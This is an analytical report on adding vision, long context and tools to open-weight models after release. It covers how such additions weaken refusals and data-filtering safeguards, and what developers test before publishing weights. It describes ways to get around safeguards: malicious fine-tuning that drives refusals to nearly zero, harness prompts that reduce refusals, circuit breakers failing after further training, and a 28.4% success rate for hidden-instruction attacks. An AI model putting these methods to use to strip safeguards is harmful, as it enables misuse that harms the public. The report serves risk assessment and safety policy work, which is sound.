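With Llama 4, in 2025, Meta moved to native training, so outsiders no longer had to add vision to its newest models.

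### GLM, Qwen and Kimi

Z.AI has published a downloadable vision model in the GLM-5 line, but it is not a version of GLM 5.2. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, the line began on 11 February 2026 with a model that accepted only text, up to 200,000 tokens. GLM-5V-Turbo followed seven weeks later. CnTechPost's *Zhipu expands AI agent push with new vision-capable coding model* (2026) describes it as a coding model meant to give agents "eyes". The Decoder reported that it was not downloadable at launch. GLM 5.2 was out by mid-June. It raised the limit to a million tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, but still accepted only text.

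The downloadable vision model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came out on 26 August. gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) calls it the first natively multimodal model in the series. It has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM 5.2, and a context window of just over a million tokens. Some of its layers use a more efficient form of attention. The others have no position encoding, so an outsider who wanted a longer window could not rescale RoPE in them. The larger GLM-5.3 came out the same month, and its download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists it as a text model.

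Alibaba followed an outside version more quickly, with its own Qwen3-VL out by October 2025 after InternVL3.5 added vision to the Qwen3 models in August. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training its text model Kimi K2 further on text and images together, and Kimi K2.6 also accepts images. By July 2026, Baseten described GLM 5.2 as unlike the flagship models of Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax because it lacked image input. Alibaba has since partly reversed course with Qwen3.8-Max, whose downloadable relative accepts only text.

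### OpenAI after gpt-oss

OpenAI's later open-weight releases have been specialised text models. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content under a policy the user writes. In 2026 the company released a model that removes personal details from text, which LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists under the Apache 2.0 licence. In August 2026 OpenAI's help page still described gpt-oss as "currently text-only". The company's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several new GPT models and an image generator, but describes none of them as open-weight.

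### The delay

| Text model | Ability | Outside version | Official version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Long context | 80K, from Zhang and colleagues, April 2024 | Llama 3.1, 128K, July 2024 | About 3 months |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Long context | 128K, from *ChatQA 2*, July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 128K, July 2024 | Less than a month |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Vision | LLaVA-style 8B model, tested in *IAA*, 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision, September 2024 | At most 5 months |
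| Qwen3 (2025) | Vision | InternVL3.5, August 2025 | Qwen3-VL, by October 2025 | At most 2 months |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Vision | InternVL3.5, August 2025 | None found by early November 2026 | More than 14 months |
| GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | Vision | Baseten, July 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, a different model, August 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

The delay for GLM depends on whether GLM-5V-Turbo, which is available only on Z.AI's own servers, counts as an official version. If it does, Z.AI was about three months ahead of Baseten's build.

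### Retrofits as a forecast

In most of these cases, an official version followed the outside one within six months. The outside version probably didn't prompt it, though. Three months after releasing Llama 3, Meta had already trained an adapter on six billion image-text pairs and written up the results, so it must have started early. Outsiders and the models' developers were probably responding to the same demand.

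The developer's own history seems to be a better guide than a retrofit, which shows that an ability is technically feasible but is little evidence of whether the developer wants to give it away. Z.AI had already built GLM-4.5V on its text model GLM-4.5-Air, as The Decoder reported, and then released GLM-4.6V in two sizes, which VentureBeat describes as open-source. From this alone, readers could have expected an open vision model in the GLM-5 line without hearing of Baseten. OpenAI had no such record, and it already sold image input through its own servers.

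### What official versions replace

A light vision retrofit is hard to justify when an official version exists on the same backbone, unless someone needs an unusual skill or wants to study how the parts fit together. Meta's adapter read text in images far better than the LLaVA-style build, and it avoided the loss of text ability that the LLaVA recipe can cause.

Long-context retrofits have held up better against the official versions that followed. Gradient's version of Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B on RULER at 128K, though not at 32K, and ProLong beat Llama 3.1 8B on most long-document tasks. Official context windows have since grown so much that fewer users need an extension. Z.AI, for example, raised its limit fivefold in about four months.

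An official version can replace a retrofit only if it is available for the model users want. GLM-5.3-Flash accepts images, but someone who wants vision on the larger GLM-5.3 still has to add it. Baseten's projector might work on GLM-5.3 with little retraining. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, GLM-5.3 keeps the base of GLM 5.2 and differs in its later training. When Meta moved its adapter from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, it only had to fine-tune the adapter and encoder. Reusing the projector would bring image input to a much better agent than GLM 5.2. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line tasks, up from 4.6 for GLM 5.2.

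Official vision models also make new retrofits easier, because builders can reuse their encoders, as Baseten and autotrust did.

### Safety assessments of the later versions

Meta assessed Llama 3.1 afresh, and the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, including a detailed safety analysis, are for the 3.1 models, not the original release. The paper has much less on the safety of image input, and most of that concerns the training data. Meta scanned the images for child sexual abuse material, removed other sexual or violent pictures and blurred every face. It also tested the model with human-written prompts about an attached image, but the passage describing these tests reports no results. The models that accepted images were still experimental, and Llama 3.2 Vision came out two months later.

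An official version can include a precaution that a retrofit lacks, such as this blurring. An adapter trained on blurred faces has little chance to learn who people are. Outside builders usually use an encoder that is already trained, and LLaVA and Baseten's model could both name famous people.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks for what it called safety evaluation and hardening, ilsoftware.it reported. The model's abilities had changed even though its base model was the same. Z.AI says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, but no outside group has certified that figure. The model's licence provides for a security review of some hosting companies above a revenue threshold. GLM-5.3-Flash, the model that accepts images, has the more permissive MIT licence, which has no such condition.

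## Whether safeguards survive the additions

Developers mainly make open-weight models safer by training them to refuse harmful requests. Some also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Adding a capability after release can weaken either safeguard, even when the person adding it means no harm.

### Refusals after visual training

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared three early vision-language models with the text models they started from. They sent both versions the same harmful requests without images, so any difference in refusals had to come from the visual training. Their tests included AdvBench, which has 500 harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo.

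The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. The last column is for models whose visual training included extra examples of refusals.

| Vision-language model | Test | Original text model | After visual training | With harmful examples removed | With safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
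| LLaVA-1.5-13B | AdvBench | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | XSTest | 5.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0.0 | 19.0 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | XSTest | 3.0 | 16.5 | Not tested | 4.0 |

All three models refused less after visual training and answered more of the safe questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the safe questions, compared with 74.0% for the original Vicuna, so it seems to have become more willing to answer questions of every kind. The scoring checked only for standard refusal phrases, so a useless answer to a harmful request still counted as a failure.

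Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, less than 0.1% of the total. Removing them helped the 7-billion-parameter model only a little. The 13-billion-parameter model recovered most of its refusals on XSTest, where it failed on two more questions than Vicuna, but its failure rate against one simple attack was still about 14 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. Llama Guard probably missed some harmful examples, so these results don't prove that harmless data alone caused the remaining difference.

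Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training. Z.AI, the developer of GLM 5.2, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

Training fewer weights did not preserve refusals either. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed on 31.0% of the unsafe XSTest questions when trained with LoRA adapters, against 26.5% with full fine-tuning. The difference disappeared after Zong and colleagues removed the flagged examples, so the adapters had probably learned more from those few examples than full fine-tuning had.

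### Restoring refusals with safety examples

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and suitable answers, which GPT-4 wrote. Some images are harmful in themselves, such as hateful memes. Each harmless image comes with one safe request and one harmful request. Adding VLGuard enlarged LLaVA's instruction data by less than half a percent, but in most cases the resulting models refused harmful requests more reliably than the original text models. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 82.4% of the safe XSTest questions.

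A builder can also add the safety examples after visual training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. The ordinary examples matter because a model trained on VLGuard alone answered only 41.6% of the safe questions.

The effect on requests with images was even larger. LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered 87.5% of harmful requests about harmless images and 72.6% of requests that came with harmful images. Both figures fell to 0.9% when VLGuard was part of the visual training. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the model might do worse on other kinds of images. However, a version trained without any privacy examples still refused all the privacy test requests with harmful images, which suggests some wider learning.

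Safety training on text did not carry over to images. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety dataset instead of VLGuard, the model refused every direct request in AdvBench but still answered 85.1% of the harmful requests about harmless images. Developers can therefore learn little from refusal tests on a text model about how it will respond once someone adds vision.

This is also a problem for retrofits that freeze the language model. Baseten's version of GLM 5.2 should still refuse harmful text-only requests. But its projector at first stopped the model from reasoning about images, and a projector that can affect reasoning might also affect whether the model refuses, so refusals need to be tested separately with images.

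Safety examples can also make a model less useful. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training on VLGuard made InternVL2-8B safer but noticeably less helpful, while LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its helpfulness. According to the paper, LLaVA stayed helpful because the ordinary examples in the mixture came from its own training data. If that is right, the method will work less well for builders who don't have their model's training data.

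### Refusals when a model has tools

A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime may still help commit one if it has tools. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by varying the detail and hints in the instructions. In one task, the agent has to find a seller of fake passports and email an order. In the harmless version, it has to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport.

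The tools are simulated, so the agent never contacts anyone. Each task needs two to eight of them. Most of the scoring uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent its email to the right address, and gives credit for partly finished tasks. A separate language model judges whether the agent refused.

The results below are percentages for direct requests, with no attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

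| Model | Refused | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 93.9 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 70.5 | 14.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 91.2 | 4.3 | 38.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 (open) | 1.1 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 48.9 | 48.4 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 85.2 | 13.5 | 82.0 |

The open models ranged from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing. The Llama models scored low on harmful tasks partly because they lacked skill, since they did badly on the harmless versions too. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that these models often wrote tool calls in the wrong format. A more forgiving harness or fine-tuning on function calls could fix that, and the models would then do better on any harmful task they didn't refuse.

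These figures don't show that tools caused the low refusal rates. To test this, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks so that a model could answer in text alone.

| Model | Refused with tools | Refused in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

All four models refused less often when they had tools. The paper reports 76 tasks, but its percentages only work out to whole numbers of tasks if there were 44. In that case, GPT-4o refused ten fewer tasks with tools than in conversation, and each Claude model refused three fewer. The evidence for a large effect therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o. None of the four is an open model.

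The prompt in the harness can change how often a model refuses requests, without any change to the model's weights. The standard prompt included instructions to use every tool needed and not to ask the user questions, which may have discouraged refusals. Prompting GPT-4o to reason before each action, as in ReAct, raised its refusal rate from 48.9% to 61.7%. Instructing it to refuse malicious requests raised the rate to 82.6%. The same two changes raised Mistral Large 2's rate from 1.1% to 10.6% and 32.7%, respectively. Tse and colleagues argue more broadly that changing where and how people use a model can greatly alter its risks, even if its capabilities stay the same.

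The tested models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current open models behave. Very long prompts have also weakened refusals in some models.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

A model can't provide information it never learned, even if it doesn't refuse to answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They varied only how much text related to biological threats they removed from the training data.

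The first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strict version removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main dataset and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality dataset used at the end of training. In the milder version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents in the second dataset and restored those it classified as harmless, so this version removed only 5.0% of that dataset. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

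O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

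| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering lowered scores on the harder test to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. On the multiple-choice test, the milder filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

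#### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of research paper the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's processing of dangerous topics. It lost its effect after a small amount of the same training.

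Circuit breaking also failed after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the removed subject. This is encouraging for retrofits, because most visual and long-context training uses general data. Such training could weaken a model's refusals without teaching it the removed subject, unless the new data covered that subject.

Determined outsiders are harder to stop. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to train for 100 steps could do thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle would be finding good data. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover other subjects as well as biology, cost over $200,000 to make.

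According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for toxic language or some narrow scientific topics, and the filtering tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts appear in relatively few documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Their models were small, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of similar size, so larger models may need more extensive filtering.

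### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use information about the filtered topic when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with the abstract in the prompt.

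The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge still helps a model understand what it reads. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, so it complemented filtering. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

A safeguard that depends on a language model not knowing something protects less as people add long context, browsing and vision, even if nobody changes the model's weights. An abstract is only a few hundred tokens long, so even Llama 2's original window could hold several. A longer window lets the user put in a whole textbook chapter or a collection of papers, so they no longer have to know which passage contains the answer. With a browsing tool, the model can look for the documents itself. With vision, it can also use scanned pages and diagrams.

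O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model would add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact on an easily found page, but weaker for information spread across many technical papers, which a model might find, combine and explain faster than a beginner could.

But finding and judging sources also takes expertise, and a filtered model may not have enough. The model has to choose good search terms, recognise which results are relevant and notice when they are wrong or contradict each other. The experiment with abstracts tested none of this. EleutherAI compares the experiment to a search that always returns the right text, with nothing misleading in it. Models also become less reliable when they combine information from many parts of a long input, so success with one short abstract doesn't guarantee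 success with fifty papers.

A more direct test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same questions and the same search tool, but not the right passage. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still offer some protection after someone added a search tool.

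## What developers test before releasing weights

An attacker can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore argue that refusal rates, which developers often use to judge a model's risk, measure only the released version. They carried out this kind of attack on gpt-oss before its release, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

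### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues call the attack malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, good reinforcement learning software and the ability to collect specialised data. They fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and ran it at its highest reasoning effort.

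To remove the model's refusals, the developers rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers self-improving AI. Wallace and colleagues did not specially train gpt-oss in this area because they thought it was far below the policy's "High" level and that some extra training would not change this. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

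### Biology

The biology version learned to search the web while it reasoned. Its training data included public and internal sets of biology questions, and laboratory protocols with mistakes inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. In early experiments, gpt-oss had fallen furthest short of human experts at finding such mistakes.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone could get from it with clever prompts.

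| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a protocol | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
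| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment went wrong | Set by 12 scientists | Lower | Clearly higher |

TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, used 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had written down from their own work. The protocols were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them. Even with its extra training, gpt-oss was still worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols.

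SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about as high as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Most of the improvement over the released gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from browsing. The clearest case is the Gryphon test, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one passed the expert baseline. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed an ability the weights already had.

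Wallace and colleagues also had many copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores. They then looked at whether the pretraining data had an effect, since OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in it by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they also say that restoring the removed documents could add to the model's abilities, and they did not try it.

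### The virology test without its images

OpenAI's usual biology tests include a virology test with laboratory pictures. Because gpt-oss can't accept images, Wallace and colleagues replaced this test with SecureBio's updated version and gave every model in the comparison only the 101 questions that don't require an image. Human experts average 22% on the original test with images.

None of the study's tests used image input. The Shanghai AI Laboratory added vision to the smaller gpt-oss model that same month, but the study's results can't be used to estimate how such a version would do on the omitted questions. A poor vision adapter might add almost nothing, but a good one could matter more in laboratory work, where a photograph may show that something has gone wrong.

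### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program or system to find a hidden string of text. The model could use a terminal with common security-testing programs and browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

OpenAI kept challenges from professional-level competitions for the final test. Training seemed to raise the score slightly, though the change was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, where an agent has to complete several steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

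Removing refusals and training with a browser had both helped in biology, but neither helped much here. The original gpt-oss already never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. The same tool can evidently make a large difference in one field and almost none in another, so a developer can't assume that a result from one field applies to the rest.

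Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on successful runs by a more capable internal OpenAI model, and having gpt-oss propose several next commands and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts are another option for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. To estimate how many it would take, they fitted this formula to their results:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

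Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for a model repeating the same failure. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 12 attempts 72% of the time. If α is 0.5, it would do so only 31% of the time.

The fitted curve implies that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of open-source code for weaknesses, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the owner.

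### How far the results reach

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harnesses were simple. Other researchers have had better results with harnesses that track the agent's progress and hand parts of the work to other agents. This especially weakens the cybersecurity result, because many of the failures they saw were general agent faults. The model wasted time on slow commands, wrote tool calls that the software could not read, and stopped too soon. A better harness can sometimes correct such faults, as Mingbird did when it kept a much smaller model from finishing early.

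The study is therefore better described as a minimum estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve than as a worst case. It is still far more informative than a refusal test, because OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers would.

The comparison with open models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. Without browsing, another open model matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. That supports their conclusion that the release added only a small risk.

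Requiring each release to add only a small risk is a weak standard if developers apply it repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues warn that each new model can be only slightly more capable than the last while the series reaches a dangerous level. Their results also apply only to gpt-oss. Open models released since then, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are much better agents, so the poor cybersecurity scores from 2025 don't indicate what those models could do.

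### How common such tests are

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation, released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and the researchers knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. None of the documentation described a staged release.

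This survey covered what developers had written, and some may have run tests without publishing them. Developers also have no standard procedure to follow. Two software toolkits from 2025 can measure a model's abilities under several kinds of tampering, but the results depend heavily on the settings, the training data and the type of attack. Casper and colleagues point out that most research has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with another, removing some of its weights or compressing it.

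Such tests may be more necessary for larger models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens with model size.

### Two releases from August 2026

Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and Z.AI then gave more people access through its own servers. This order gives a developer a chance to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

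According to the framework, developers need to fine-tune a model as an attacker would and test the worst case before an open release. The framework's account of GLM-5.3 relies on a public statement by Z.AI. It includes no test results and doesn't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model this way.

Meta has published more detail about Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model it released on 10 August. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as small enough to run on a PC with one consumer graphics card. The model as released includes image input, tool use and a context window of at least 131,072 tokens, so Meta's tests could cover abilities that outsiders had to add to gpt-oss.

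Muse Glimmer's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives scores on six chemistry and biology tests. On SecureBio's virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, between two open models of similar size, Qwen3.6-27B at 33.7% and Gemma 4 31B at 43.5%. It isn't clear from the card whether the questions included their images. Kimi K3, which Meta tested for comparison, scored 48.0% and also scored higher than Muse Glimmer on the other five tests.

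Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats, because it is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open models such as Kimi K3. The comparison with Kimi K3 is weaker evidence, since many people who can run Muse Glimmer at home could not run a model that large. The comparison with models of similar size is more relevant and supports Meta's conclusion.

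Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's cybersecurity rating of "moderate or lower" from a comparison with Muse Spark 1.0, rather than from tests of Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark 1.0 is a larger and generally stronger Meta model with that rating, which Meta evaluated in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta used the same reasoning for the risk of losing control of Muse Glimmer. The inference is reasonable for the two models as Meta built them, but it is less reliable for a version of Muse Glimmer that someone has trained further for hacking. The model card describes no adversarial fine-tuning.

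Meta tested Muse Glimmer in ordinary uses, including questions about images, together with filters that screen prompts and answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. Meta also tested the model against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, and 28.4% of them succeeded.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says the company will publish a new safety report if it gives a released model new tools, a new harness or a new type of input that materially increases the model's dangerous capabilities. Meta also promises to update a report when it opens the weights of a model it had kept closed. These commitments cover only the changes Meta itself makes to its most advanced models, not changes by outsiders. Meta doesn't count Muse Glimmer among those models, but assessed it anyway as a precaution.

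Muse Spark 1.2 will be a stronger test of the policy. On the day Muse Glimmer came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too.

### Tests by other organisations

Once the weights are public, other organisations can run tests that the developer left out, as Meta did with Kimi K3. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report, cited by Tse and colleagues, that compared leading open-weight models with the most advanced models on cybersecurity. Such tests can help defenders prepare, but they come too late to change the decision to release.

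The table shows which configurations the published accounts of these safety and dangerous-capability tests cover.

| Model | Tested by | Text | Images | Context beyond the release window | Tools | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, with SecureBio | Yes | No, the model accepts only text | None reported | Browser and terminal | Yes, for refusals, biology and cybersecurity |
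| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI and vetted partners | Yes, but no results given | No, the model accepts only text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Yes | Yes for ordinary uses, not stated for chemistry and biology | None reported | Yes, for hidden instructions | None on the model card |
| Kimi K3 | Meta, for comparison | Yes, in chemistry and biology | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None on Muse Glimmer's card |

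## Whether assessments should cover likely additions

Developers could test a model with common additions, such as vision or tool use, before they publish its weights. The case for doing so is that outsiders' additions are easy to predict and nobody can undo a release. The main objections are that there are too many possible additions to test, and that most of them produce models no better than ones people can already download.

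### Reasons to test

A developer can't recall published weights, so testing is more useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or keep the weights private.

Outsiders tend to make the same few additions, such as attaching an existing vision encoder, so a developer can test these without predicting new techniques. One vision retrofit of gpt-oss cost only about $20.

Most users don't have to retrofit a model themselves. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users who run whatever they download to organisations with resources like the developer's. They point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Retrofits such as Baseten's projector spread the same way.

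People have modified open models for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. These cases are weaker evidence about harm from retrofits, because the image generators could already produce pictures before anyone altered them.

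Several additions together may also make a task possible when none of them would alone. Suppose a task requires a model to read a diagram, operate a program and keep track of a long record, and a failure at any of these ruins the task. The released model has a 10% chance of success at each, and a suitable retrofit raises one of them to 80%. If the three are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

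- As released: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%
- With one retrofit: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8%
- With two: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4%
- With all three: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%

A developer who tested each retrofit alone would conclude that it was almost useless. The numbers in this example are invented, though, and real combinations can help less than expected. The InternVL3.5 version of gpt-oss-20b usually found the right item on a screen but completed only about a tenth of its tasks. Published tests rarely add several abilities to one model separately and then together, so it is unclear how much combining them helps on real tasks.

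### Objections and replies

#### Too many combinations

A developer who considers five encoders, four context lengths, five harnesses and ten fine-tuned versions already has 1,000 configurations, too many to run a full set of safety tests on each.

The developer could instead test one configuration that combines the strongest available version of each addition. Its results would set an upper limit for the other configurations only if no addition lowered scores, but some do. Visual training more than halved Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics, for example, and a fixed YaRN factor can lower scores on short texts. The developer should therefore also test versions that each leave out one addition. With four additions, that makes six configurations: the released model, the full combination, and the four versions with one addition missing.

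This makes the number of tests manageable, but it can't cover additions that don't exist yet. The best public encoder at release may be poor compared with those available a year later.

#### Better models are already available

Someone who wants an open model that can operate a computer has little reason to build a worse one from gpt-oss when they can download Kimi K2.6, which accepts images as released. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. On this view, testing a mediocre retrofit would waste effort.

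The argument is strong for a model that is well behind the best open ones in every respect, since no plausible projector would make up the difference. It is much weaker for the most capable open-weight text model of its time. Even with poor vision, that model could be the best available for a task that needs a lot of reasoning and only a rough look at a picture. A small retrofitted model may also run on hardware that can't hold a larger model with built-in vision. To know whether the retrofit adds risk, the developer has to compare the retrofitted model with the alternatives, which requires at least some testing.

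#### Fine-tuning tests may already cover the risk

OpenAI assumed a well-funded attacker in its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss. Such an attacker should produce a more dangerous model than any hobbyist could make in a weekend, so separate tests of cheap retrofits might seem unnecessary.

Fine-tuning on text is a persuasive test of a model's knowledge and refusals in text, but it can't show how well the model would answer questions that depend on a photograph. A user could describe the photograph in words, but a novice may not know which details matter. The test also gives only a weak upper limit on performance in long agent tasks, because OpenAI used simple harnesses.

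#### The burden on small developers

Tests of dangerous capabilities require specialists and private question sets that a university group or start-up may not have. If every release required these tests, only large companies might be able to publish open models.

Tse and colleagues would match the amount of testing to a model's capability. They recommend the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for models that exceed the best closed ones. For models well below that level, they think a simplified evaluation and community self-governance are enough. Most small developers would therefore have little to do. A small company with a very capable model would still face a heavy burden, but a model isn't safer because its developer is small. The company could reduce that burden by sharing tests with other developers.

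### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

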